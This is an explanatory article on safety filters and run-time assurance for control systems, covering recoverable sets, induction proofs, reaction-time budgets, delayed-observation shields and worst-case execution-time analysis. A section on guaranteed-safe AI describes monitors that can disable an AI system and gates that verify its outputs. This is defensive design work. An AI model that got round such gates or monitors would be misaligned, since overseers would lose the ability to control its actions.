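# How Fast a Safety Check Must Run, and How Much of the Proof Can Be Done in Advance

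## What it means to check an action before it is carried out

A control system repeatedly measures the current situation, chooses an action and carries it out. When a learned policy, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, chooses the actions, engineers can rarely prove in advance that every action it might choose is safe. They can instead put a small trusted component, the *gate*, between the policy and the machine. The gate examines each proposed action before it takes effect and lets it through, alters it or replaces it. Control engineers usually call a gate a safety filter, while aerospace engineers use the term run time assurance.

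With this arrangement, engineers base the safety proof on the gate instead of the policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that the proof then gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the policy. But the gate has to check each action by a deadline, because the machine is already moving. Designers therefore have to choose how much of the safety proof to finish *offline*, before operation starts, and how much to leave *online*, for when the proposed action is known.

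### The loop and its parts

The *plant* is the physical or software system under control. Its *state* is a list of numbers sufficient to predict its behaviour; for a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead, the distance to the obstacle and the speed are enough. In every *control period*, the fixed time between one decision and the next, the sensors deliver a new estimate of the state and the *untrusted controller* proposes an action. The gate then runs its *check*, a computation on the state and the proposed action. The actuators (brakes, motors, valves) apply the action that the gate outputs. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the gate should first keep the plant within its safety constraints and then, as far as those constraints allow, stay close to the proposed action.

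The untrusted controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The plant does not have to be a vehicle. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to a hypothetical conversation, in which the filter changes what an AI system says so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

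To judge an action before it happens, the gate needs a prediction, and the prediction comes from a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the plant and its surroundings respond to actions. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $d_k$ a disturbance. The disturbance stands for everything the model cannot predict exactly, such as wind, worn motors and errors in the model itself. Designers commonly assume only that it stays within some set $D$.

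### Why a safe next state is not enough

A check that rejects an action only when the predicted next state is an accident will miss some dangerous actions, because plants have momentum. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to explain why they separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the plant can be kept within the rules.

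Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that guarantee a deceleration of $b = 5$ m/s². Under full braking it stops after $v/b = 4$ seconds. Its average speed on the way is $v/2$, so it covers

$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

If $s$ is the distance to the obstacle, the car can still stop in time exactly when $v^2 \le 2bs$. Full braking is the car's *fallback*, the action, plan or controller that takes over when the gate blocks a proposed action. The states that satisfy the inequality form the fallback's *recoverable set*, the states from which it can keep the plant safe from then on.

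Suppose the car is 42 m from the obstacle, 2 m more than it needs, and the gate decides every tenth of a second. Three possible proposals lead to these states one period later:

| Proposed action | Distance left | Speed | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.99 m | 20.2 m/s | 40.80 m | −0.81 m |
| Hold speed | 40.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.00 m | 0 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40.03 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.03 m | 2.00 m |

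None of the three actions causes a collision within the tenth of a second, and a check on collisions alone would keep allowing "hold speed" until the car was 2 m from the obstacle. A check on recoverability rejects acceleration now. It allows the car to hold speed for one period, and in the next it will allow only full braking. The figures assume that measuring, checking and applying the brakes take no time; any real delay adds to the 40 m.

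The recoverable set depends as much on the fallback as on the plant. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop and the gate intervenes at twice the distance. Hsu and colleagues remark that some recoverable set is usually easy to find, since a robot in a static environment can avoid collisions by never moving. It is harder to find one large enough to leave the machine useful. The largest possible set, which control theorists call the viability kernel, contains every state from which at least one control strategy could keep the plant safe.

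Some plants cannot stop, so a fallback has to aim for a different safe state. Hobbs and colleagues list holding circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses landing for an aerial vehicle, defined as the states with zero altitude and zero velocity. A software plant needs an equivalent, but what counts as "stopped" may be much less clear for software than for a car.

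### The induction behind every gate

The recoverable set $R$ must contain no accident states, and from any state in $R$ the fallback must lead to another state in $R$ under every disturbance $d$ in $D$. At state $x$, the gate admits a proposed action $u$ only if $f(x,u,d)$ lies in $R$ for every $d$ in $D$. Otherwise it applies the fallback.

Safety for all time follows by induction. Suppose the plant starts in $R$ and is in $R$ at step $k$. If the gate admits the proposal, the check has established that the next state is in $R$. If the gate rejects it, the fallback acts and keeps the plant in $R$. In both cases the plant is in $R$ at step $k+1$, so it is in $R$ at every step. Since $R$ contains no accident states, no accident occurs.

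The argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, which may be brilliant, broken or hostile. Hsu and colleagues prove a general form of the result and derive several apparently different kinds of safety filter as special cases. They also note that the fallback may never act, because the gate only has to preserve the option of using it. Logicians state the same argument as a rule about program loops, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) extends to systems that mix computation with physical motion. To show that a property holds after any number of rounds, one finds an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, is preserved by each round and implies the property. For the car, the invariant is $v^2 \le 2bs$, which implies $s \ge 0$, so the car has not passed through the obstacle.

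Each premise can fail in practice. If an engineer switches the gate on when the car is already 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car will still hit it at 10 m/s under full braking. Hsu and colleagues warn that a model with discrete steps can also miss an accident between two steps. That can't happen in the car example because the car only moves forward, so if it is short of the obstacle at the end of a period, it was short of it throughout.

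The most serious premise is that the world model is accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when the model assumes 5. The true stopping distance is 50 m, so a car that the gate admitted at 40 m, correctly according to the model, hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. As Platzer points out, proving a model of a bouncing ball safe and renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer. Designers can allow for this by assuming the worst braking they consider possible, but this leads to *conservatism*, the rejection of actions that would have been safe. On a dry road with 8 m/s² available, the car needs only 25 m, so a gate that assumes 5 m/s² brakes 15 m too early. Measurement errors cause the same problems as model errors, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, requires a safety filter to have fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty.

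### Where the proof work can go

Every safety check that runs before an action has to establish that the action leads to a recoverable state. Designers can do most of that work in any of three places.

Designers can compute the recoverable set in advance and store it. A standard method assigns each state the largest margin from failure that control can guarantee at every future moment, and the states with a margin of zero or more make up the set. Online, the gate predicts the next state and looks up its margin, which is quick. The offline computation is harder because the table grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 entries and a plant with six needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables for general nonlinear plants. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate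 Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) still recommends the numerical method only for plants with few state variables and an explicit model, and turns to learned approximations for larger ones.

A second possibility is to prove offline that some formula is *sufficient* for safety, and to evaluate only the formula online. For the car, with a control period $T$ and a proposed acceleration $a$, the formula could be

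$$(v+aT)^2 \le 2b\left(s - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right),$$

provided that the car does not come to rest within the period. The left side is the square of the next speed, and the bracket is the next distance. A proof covers all real values of $s$, $v$ and $a$ at once, where a grid holds only sampled points, and at run time the gate inserts the measured numbers and does a few multiplications. Platzer describes a method of this type in which the theorem prover does most of the work ahead of time and a few measurements during operation supply the part that no one can prove beforehand, namely that the real plant is behaving as the model predicts.

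The remaining option is to check at the moment of action. The gate simulates the fallback from the state that the proposed action would produce, and admits the action if the simulated plant reaches safety. A finite simulation is enough if it ends in a small set of states that designers already know to be safe forever. For the car, that means simulating about four seconds of braking and confirming that it stops before the obstacle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same approach for automated driving, in which the vehicle verifies that a path to a safe state exists and nobody has to compute the largest recoverable set.

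Hobbs and colleagues describe the trade-offs of simulating online instead of relying on a safe set computed offline. Simulation remains feasible for plants with many state variables, and when the surroundings change, the gate only has to update the simulation, whereas a stored set would need recomputing. But each check takes longer, and the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre grows longer. The simulation also tests only a finite number of points along the path. Designers often combine the two methods, using a larger safe set computed offline to permit a shorter simulation online.

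### What kind of guarantee results

The induction yields a guarantee *for all time*, meaning that no accident occurs at any step for any disturbance in $D$. A *finite-horizon* guarantee covers only the next $H$ steps, and by itself it may be of little use. If the car is 21 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, holding speed is safe for one second, since the car ends that second 1 m short of the obstacle. But a collision was already unavoidable at the start, because even full braking from 21 m leads to an impact at nearly 14 m/s. A finite-horizon guarantee becomes useful when it also requires the plant to be in a recoverable state at the end of the horizon.

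The other way to weaken the promise is to bound the probability of an accident. This requires a world model with probabilities, usually a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for each pair of state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Most uses also attach a reward to each step, but the probability of an accident does not depend on it. For the car, the process might give the brakes a 99 percent chance of full grip in a given period and a 1 percent chance of half grip.

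A bound on the probability of an accident in each step is much weaker than the same bound for a whole journey. If the risk in any step is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever has happened before, then the probability of completing $n$ steps without an accident is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the chance of an accident in that hour could be as high as 3.5 percent. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more wary of them in driving, where the most important events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them.

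### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same ingredients for AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. In the car example, these are the equations of motion, the requirement $s \ge 0$ and the proof of the braking inequality.

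The guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof concise enough for people to read and check. They argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. The verifier may examine the AI system itself or only its output. If it examines only the output, the system can remain a black box, and Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of verification a "gate". Their eight examples, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, outline problems and possible solutions. Critics dispute whether anyone can build adequate models and specifications for open-ended settings.

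In addition to the proof, Dalrymple and colleagues want deployed systems to have monitors that look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disable the AI system if they find any. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so they also call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the physical system to a safe state. In their automated vehicle example, the backup has a more restricted specification to meet and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it can still work when the main model has failed. They also suggest approving an AI system's output only for a limited time, after which operations shut down or switch to a safe mode unless a new verification has succeeded. A shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time to finish it.

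## How fast a check must be

The 40 m stopping distance in the braking example assumes that measuring, checking and applying the brakes take no time, but a real car keeps moving while they happen. To find how slow a check can be, designers calculate how far the plant could move before a correction reaches it.

### The reaction interval

Suppose a sensor measures the car's position at time zero and again one control period $T$ later. The second measurement reaches the gate after a further delay $\tau_s$, since the sensor needs time to process and send its data. The check then takes a time $\tau_c$, and the brakes take $\tau_a$ to respond. A decision based on the second measurement therefore takes effect at time

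$$R = T + \tau_s + \tau_c + \tau_a.$$

$R$ is the *reaction interval*, the longest time from a measurement to the moment when a decision based on the next measurement can take effect. If trouble started immediately after a measurement, the car could carry on for the whole of $R$ before the gate could respond.

With a period of 50 ms, a sensor delay of 20 ms, a check of 20 ms and a brake delay of 10 ms, $R$ is 100 ms. Halving the check time would shorten $R$ by only a tenth. But if one processor runs the checks one after another, the period cannot be shorter than the check, so a check longer than 50 ms also lengthens the period, and its time counts twice in $R$. With the same sensor and brakes, a check of 485 ms makes $R$ at least one second.

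*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) combines sensor delay, actuator delay, sampling and computation into a single upper bound on the robot's reaction time. The robot may react sooner but never later. Without a bound, nobody could prove the robot safe, because its controller might never run. Each term in $R$ therefore has to be a worst case, so the check needs a proven limit on its execution time. A check that usually takes 20 ms but occasionally takes 485 ms counts as a 485 ms check, unless the gate has a safe response to an overrun.

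### The stopping distance with delay

Assume the worst about the untrusted controller, namely that it accelerates at the car's maximum rate $A$ for the whole reaction interval. The car covers $Rv + \tfrac{1}{2}AR^2$ in that time and reaches a speed of $v + AR$. Braking from that speed takes another $(v+AR)^2/(2b)$. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{(v+AR)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{A}{b}\left(Rv + \frac{A}{2}R^2\right),$$

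and adding the distance covered before braking gives the total,

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}R^2 + Rv\right).$$

The first term is the old stopping distance. The last bracket is the distance covered during the reaction interval. Each metre of it costs a further $A/b$ metres, because the car has also gained speed that it must lose again. For the car at 20 m/s, with $A = 2$ m/s² and $b = 5$ m/s², the results are:

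| Reaction interval | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 40.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 54.4 m |
| 1 s | 69.4 m |
| 2 s | 101.6 m |

The figure for 0.1 s agrees with the earlier example, in which the gate rejected acceleration at 42 m.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* proves that the formula is sufficient for a robot that drives forward along circular arcs. The robot may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the formula requires. The theorem prover KeYmaera confirmed that such a robot never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the values of $A$, $b$ and $R$. The invariant in the proof is only that the distance exceeds $v^2/(2b)$. The test for acceleration requires extra distance so that the invariant still holds at the next decision.

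An obstacle that can move at up to $V$ makes delay more expensive. It may approach during the whole time that the car needs to react and stop, which adds

$$V\left(R + \frac{v+AR}{b}\right).$$

For an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s, the car needs 84.2 m if $R$ is 0.1 s and 123.4 m if $R$ is 1 s. The guarantee is also weaker, since it ensures only that the car will be stationary if a collision occurs. A stronger version leaves the other vehicle enough room to stop as well, so its formula also includes that vehicle's reaction time and braking distance.

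### From distance to deadline

A slow check can be as safe as a fast one if the gate uses the correct $R$, but it restricts the untrusted controller more. With a one-second reaction interval, the controller may not accelerate within 69.4 m of an obstacle, compared with 42.8 m for an interval of a tenth of a second.

If the delay $R$ is long enough, the gate cannot allow full acceleration at any speed. Suppose the car's sensors reach 100 m ahead, and the gate must allow for an obstacle just beyond that range. At 20 m/s, the gate can allow full acceleration only if $R$ is below about 1.95 s. Once $R$ exceeds about 8.5 s, it cannot allow full acceleration even from rest, because the car would travel more than 71 m before the gate could respond and would then be going too fast to stop in the remaining distance.

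Plants that are unstable without constant correction, such as a balanced pole, reach this limit much sooner. Let $x$ be the deviation from balance and suppose that it obeys $\dot{x} = \lambda x + u$, where the actuator's push $u$ can be at most $U$ in either direction. The actuator can bring the plant back only while $|x| < U/\lambda$. Starting from perfect balance, a full push for a time $R$ produces a deviation of

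$$\frac{U}{\lambda}\left(e^{\lambda R} - 1\right),$$

which is below $U/\lambda$ only if $R < \ln 2/\lambda$. That is the time in which an uncorrected deviation doubles. If the deviation doubles in 0.2 s and the reaction interval is longer than that, no state exists in which the gate can leave the untrusted controller free to choose any push.

Designers can also work backwards from an acceptable distance to a deadline. If they accept 44 m for the car instead of 40, $R$ can be at most about 0.14 s. The sensor and the brakes take 30 ms of this, leaving about 110 ms for the period and the check together. On a single processor that runs one check per period, the check must finish within about 55 ms. At the car's speed, each additional 10 ms of reaction interval adds about 28 cm to the distance.

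### Predicting the state at the time of action

A gate can be fast on average and use an accurate model but still check a proposed action from the wrong state. It uses the state it measured before the check, and that state may have changed by the time the action takes effect.

Suppose the delays for sensing, checking and actuation add up to 0.5 s and the control period is 0.1 s. A gate that ignores the delays lets the car hold 20 m/s until the measured distance falls below 42 m. By the time the brakes respond, the car has travelled another 10 m and has less than 32 m left. It hits the obstacle at at least about 9 m/s, although every check was correct for the state the gate examined.

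The gate can account for the delay by predicting forward. It has a record of the commands already on their way to the actuators, so it can run the world model from the measured state through the delay and check the proposal from the resulting state. In the example, it subtracts 10 m from the measured distance and starts braking 10 m earlier. Prediction is also less cautious than putting a longer $R$ into the stopping formula. With $R = 0.6$ s, the formula requires 57.3 m before the car may accelerate, because it assumes maximum acceleration throughout that time. If the recorded commands hold the car's speed constant for the first half second, a gate that uses prediction requires only 52.8 m. If the model is uncertain, the prediction yields a set of possible states, and the action must be safe starting from each of them.

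Recent work applies the same idea to barrier functions. A barrier function is non-negative on a safe set, and the gate constrains its rate of change so that the state cannot leave the set. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) evaluates this constraint at the predicted state and adds a term for prediction error, which disappears if the prediction is exact. For a delay of $\tau$, the proof covers only the time from $\tau$ onwards. The gate's first decision takes effect only after $\tau$ seconds, so safety before then has to be assumed separately.

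*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay that the check itself causes. Many barrier-function gates solve a small optimisation problem for each action, and engineers usually analyse them as if the solution were instantaneous. The paper proposes a method for linear systems in which the gate starts a new computation only when one of two running totals reaches its threshold. The totals build up and leak away like the charge in a simple model of a neuron. The first tracks how close the plant is to violating the barrier condition, and the second tracks how far the current action has drifted from what the ordinary controller would choose. The first total's threshold is low enough to leave a sufficient safety margin until the new action applies.

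The new action always takes effect at a prescribed time, and the gate stores any solution that is ready early. This lets the gate calculate with one known delay instead of a varying one. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the method kept the spacecraft safe with fewer optimisations than a gate that ran periodically with a margin for delay.

### The 2Δ rule

A gate can run at fixed intervals instead of examining every proposal. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots in which a decision module runs once every $\Delta$ seconds and puts either the untrusted controller or the fallback in charge. Between runs, the untrusted controller can issue any command, so the module has to account for every action that the plant could physically carry out.

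Let $t_{\text{exit}}(x)$ be the shortest time in which any sequence of actions could take the plant from state $x$ out of the fallback's recoverable set. The module switches to the fallback if

$$t_{\text{exit}}(x) \le 2\Delta.$$

The factor of two comes from two consecutive waits. If the module leaves the untrusted controller in charge at time $t$, it does not check again until $t + \Delta$. The fallback also runs periodically, with a period of up to $\Delta$, so its first action after a switch may come as late as $t + 2\Delta$. A threshold of $\Delta$ would be too low. If the exit time were $1.2\Delta$ at time $t$, the module would leave the untrusted controller in charge, the plant could leave the recoverable set at $t + 1.2\Delta$, and the fallback might not act until $0.8\Delta$ later.

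With the correct threshold, safety follows by induction. Whenever the module leaves the untrusted controller in charge, the plant needs more than $2\Delta$ to exit the recoverable set, so more than $\Delta$ remains at the next run. If the module switches then, the fallback acts within $\Delta$, while the plant is still in the set, and keeps it there.

For the car, $2\Delta$ replaces $R$ in the stopping formula. A module that runs every half second has to intervene at 69.4 m. In practice it should intervene earlier, because the formal model in *SOTER* treats each computation as instantaneous. Designers have to allow separately for the time that sensing, computing and braking take.

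Desai and colleagues note that a large $\Delta$ leaves the slower, safe controller in control over a wider band of states, while a small $\Delta$ can make the system switch back and forth more often. They leave the choice to the programmer.

A gate that could act with no delay could wait until the exit time was zero. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) constructs gates of this kind for systems whose safety rules contain time limits. In one example, a light that is off must blink at least once every three time units. The gate acts only when waiting any longer would make a violation unavoidable. In a physical plant with a reaction interval, acting then would be too late.

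### Delay-resilient shields

Many gates use a finite model, in which the plant and its surroundings move between a limited number of states in discrete steps. Such a gate is called a *shield*. The standard construction treats safety as a turn-based game between the controller and the environment, which the environment wins if an accident occurs. Solving the game offline gives, for each state, the set of actions after which the controller can still avoid accidents forever.

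*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to a shield that receives its observations $k$ steps late. In effect, the shield has to fix each action $k$ steps ahead. It has the last observed state and the $k$ actions since then, but no record of what the environment did in the meantime. It can allow a new action only if the action is safe in every state the environment could have brought about.

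The algorithm starts from the solution for zero delay and adds one step of delay at a time. To find the actions that are safe with delay $k+1$, it applies the oldest action in the queue to the observed state and lists all the states that could follow. For each of these states, it has already computed which actions are safe with delay $k$, given the rest of the queue. It keeps only the actions that are safe for all of them.

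A state is *controllable* under delay $k$ if some queue of $k$ actions exists for which the shield still has a safe next action. Every state that is controllable under delay $k+1$ is also controllable under delay $k$, because the shield can hold each observation back for a step and use the same strategy. Increasing the delay can therefore only remove controllable states, and the algorithm discards the lost states before moving to the next delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives an example of a robot on a 7-by-9 grid with two unsafe cells, where the environment can also push the robot one cell each turn. Every safe cell remains controllable with a delay of one or two steps, but four cells become uncontrollable with a delay of three.

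The shield needs the queue. In another example, Cano Córdoba shows a state from which the shield has a safe action only if it keeps a record of its last action. But the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay, and so do the worst-case time and memory needed to solve the game.

#### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver program. In the first scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic control, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car behaved. The model recorded each car's distance to the crossing in steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for the two cars. Every half second, a car could accelerate, brake or coast.

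The shields allowed for delays of zero to three steps, or up to 1.5 seconds. Those designed for longer delays braked earlier and intervened for longer. They also switched on and off several times in a single run, because they were designed for the other car's worst behaviour, which often did not happen. No collision occurred for any of the starting positions and speeds tested. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 for two and 167 for three. This computation happens offline, so it does not lengthen the reaction interval.

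In the second scenario, pedestrians could move 1 m in any direction at each step. The car again braked earlier as the delay grew, and it never violated the safety specification. But the simulation occasionally entered states where the shield had no safe action, because the model's coarse steps did not match the simulator's continuous motion. The proof no longer applied in those states. The model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, which gave the cars some extra margin.

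A separate experiment measured how delay affects performance. A robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions between them. The robot's average score over 100 runs of 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122. These figures are for shields that replaced unsafe actions with ones that led as far as possible from any accident. Shields that instead steered towards states controllable under long delays did about as well.

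### Control periods in practice

The parts of one machine can run at very different rates. Desai and colleagues give the following periods in the example code for a surveillance drone, and the CARLA shields add a slower case:

| Component | Control period |
|---|---|
| Drone: untrusted motion controller | 10 ms |
| Drone: fallback controller | 60 ms |
| Drone: decision module | 150 ms |
| Simulated car: shield at a crossing | 500 ms |

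The drone's decision module runs once for every 15 actions of the untrusted controller. This is enough because the $2\Delta$ rule covers anything the controller might do in the next 300 ms, during which the drone travels 1.5 m at 5 m/s. A gate that checked each action separately would intervene later, but on a single processor it would have to finish every check within 10 ms.

A software plant may have no physical deadline. If an AI agent proposes to delete a file and nothing else can change the file system, a slow check only makes the agent wait. If other programs can change the files before the deletion, the gate has the same problem as the car with an old measurement. The gate must then lock the files, allow for every change the other programs could make, or repeat the check at the moment of deletion.

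## Proving that a check meets its deadline

The reaction interval has to include the check's *worst-case execution time*, which is the longest time the check can take on given hardware over all permitted inputs and starting states of the processor. The starting state matters because a processor keeps recently used instructions and data in a small, fast memory called the *cache*, and a program runs much faster if the cache already holds what it needs.

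An average doesn't show how long the slowest run takes. A measured maximum is better evidence, but it covers only the measured runs. Suppose a check runs a million times in tests and never takes longer than 20 ms. Even if the tests are a random sample of real operation, up to three checks per million could still exceed 20 ms, at 95 percent confidence. At ten checks a second, that could mean an overrun about every nine hours.

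Tests are rarely a random sample, however. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008) warn in *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*, the classic survey of the field, that the longest measured time will generally underestimate the true worst case. A gate has an additional problem because its safety proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, which may propose the actions that take longest to check. Timings recorded with a well-behaved policy do not cover that case.

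### Bounding the time from the code

*Static analysis* derives an upper bound on running time from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. No method can do this for every program, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting the iterations of every loop and by forbidding recursion or limiting its depth.

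The analysis tool divides the program into *basic blocks*, sequences of instructions that the processor can enter only at the start and leave only at the end, and draws a graph of the jumps between them. It then needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) gives the example of a loop that repeats while a variable $x$, initially zero or more, is less than 5. The loop's test runs at most six times, five to continue and once to leave. If the tool cannot work out a limit, the programmer has to supply one, and a mistake in it can make the final bound too low.

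Next, the tool searches for the longest path. Suppose a gate applies the stopping formula to each of up to 20 obstacles. The loop test takes 2 processor cycles, the formula for a stationary obstacle takes 40 and the formula for a moving one takes 70. If these blocks run $n_t$, $n_s$ and $n_m$ times, the tool maximises

$$2n_t + 40n_s + 70n_m$$

subject to $n_t = n_s + n_m + 1$ and $n_s + n_m \le 20$. The maximum is 1,442 cycles, when all 20 obstacles are moving. If the designers can guarantee that at most five of them move, they add $n_m \le 5$ and the bound falls to 992.

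This method is called *integer linear programming* because the unknowns are whole numbers and all the expressions are linear. With it, the tool doesn't have to list every path, and even this small loop has more than a million. Solving the problem can still take exponential time. An approximate solution doesn't help because, as Wilhelm and colleagues point out, a path slightly shorter than the longest one gives an unsafe estimate.

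The time each block takes depends on the cache. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) describes an open-source analysis tool for two inexpensive microcontrollers. On one of them, the ESP32-C6, an addition takes 1 cycle but a cache miss takes about 347. For each point in the program, the tool calculates which instructions are guaranteed to be in the cache, whatever path the program took to get there. It counts a fetch as fast only if the instruction is in that set, and otherwise adds the full time of a miss.

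The tool also treats the first pass through a loop separately from later ones, because the first pass usually loads the instructions that the others reuse. Wilhelm and colleagues show that if one pass in a hundred is slow and the rest take half as long, assuming the slow time for all of them nearly doubles the bound.

Hölscher and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements on a standard set of test programs. Some of the results for the ESP32-C6 are:

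| Program | Longest measured run (cycles) | Computed bound (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine transform | 1,867 | 2,266 | 1.2 |
| Matrix multiplication | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
| Selecting a number by rank | 2,433 | 596,399 | 245 |
| Sorting | 3,232 | 1,185,475 | 367 |

Matrix multiplication performs the same operations whatever the numbers are, so its bound is close to the measured time. The time to sort a list depends on its initial order, and Hölscher and colleagues ran each program on only one input. The large gap between the bound and the measured time for sorting may come partly from slower inputs they didn't test, and partly from the analysis overestimating the worst case.

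A static bound also depends on the processor model. Hölscher and colleagues built theirs largely from measurements and do not claim it is correct. An error in the model would affect every bound without being noticed. The tool does give a warning when it cannot analyse part of a program. On the other microcontroller, it marked eight bounds as unsound, and five of those were lower than the measured time.

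### Timing anomalies

On many fast processors, a static analysis tool cannot safely assume the slower outcome whenever it is uncertain, although doing so would simplify the analysis. These processors overlap the execution of successive instructions in a *pipeline* and guess which way the program will branch so that they can fetch instructions early.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a *timing anomaly*, in which a locally slower event shortens the total time, on the Motorola ColdFire 5307. If the next instruction is in the cache, the processor has time to fetch ahead along the wrong branch, and the useless instructions displace useful ones from the cache. If the next instruction is not in the cache, the delay prevents the wrong fetch. The miss adds less delay than the wrong fetch would have, so the program finishes sooner.

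The tool then has to follow both possibilities at every uncertain point, which can produce a very large number of cases. Anomalies also make measurement less reliable. On such a processor, emptying the cache before each test may not create the worst starting state, and testing every state is impractical. Hölscher and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing chips simple enough to analyse without a pipeline model.

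### Interference between processor cores

Most modern processors have several cores that share memory and often part of the cache. A program on another core can displace the gate's data from the cache or delay its memory requests, so the same check on the same input takes longer.

*Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that overestimates cache interference less than earlier methods. It considers the order in which a program uses its data, since an access from another core can only affect what the program uses afterwards. Its interference estimates were 52 percent lower on average than those of existing methods, and its bounds on total execution time were 9 percent lower.

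Aviation guidance requires developers to demonstrate the maximum credible interference on such processors. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) derives a formal bound and constructs a hostile workload that reaches it, so no smaller bound would be safe. The bound holds only for hardware that meets the paper's restrictions. Designers can also choose hardware that gives each core fixed time slots on the memory bus, so the gate's wait does not grow when the other cores are busy.

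### Statistical bounds

If a processor is too complex for static analysis, engineers can estimate how often a check will exceed a given time. They measure many runs, fit a probability distribution to the slowest ones and extrapolate to times longer than any they observed.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) estimates an upper limit on the running time of a program that infers people's posture from radar. It extrapolates from 10,000 runs in each operating mode to the time that only one run in a million should exceed. Such a run is a hundred times rarer than the rarest one expected in a sample of this size. The paper calls the result a high-confidence probabilistic bound and does not claim to prove that overruns are impossible.

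The usual extrapolation assumes that the runs are independent, but consecutive checks in a control system tend to be similar. For example, a car approaching a crowded crossing may run many slow checks in a row. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), which analyses a program for aligning sensor scans, treats the extrapolation as invalid if the samples are dependent or the fit is poor, and then presents the resulting numbers only as diagnostics. Probabilistic bounds also depend on assumptions about hardware and operating conditions, as *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) notes, so a new program on a neighbouring core can invalidate them.

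### Which checks are easy to bound

The form of the check largely determines whether engineers can find a useful bound:

| Check | What determines its running time | Difficulty of bounding it |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, such as the stopping formula | A fixed list of additions and multiplications | Easy |
| Table lookup | A fixed number of memory accesses | Easy |
| Neural network of fixed size | The sizes of its layers | Easy on simple hardware |
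| Iterative optimisation solver | The number of iterations | Hard |
| Reachability with adaptive steps | The number and length of the steps | Hard |
| SMT solver | The size of the search | Very hard |
| General proof search | The size of the search, which may be infinite | Impossible without a cut-off |

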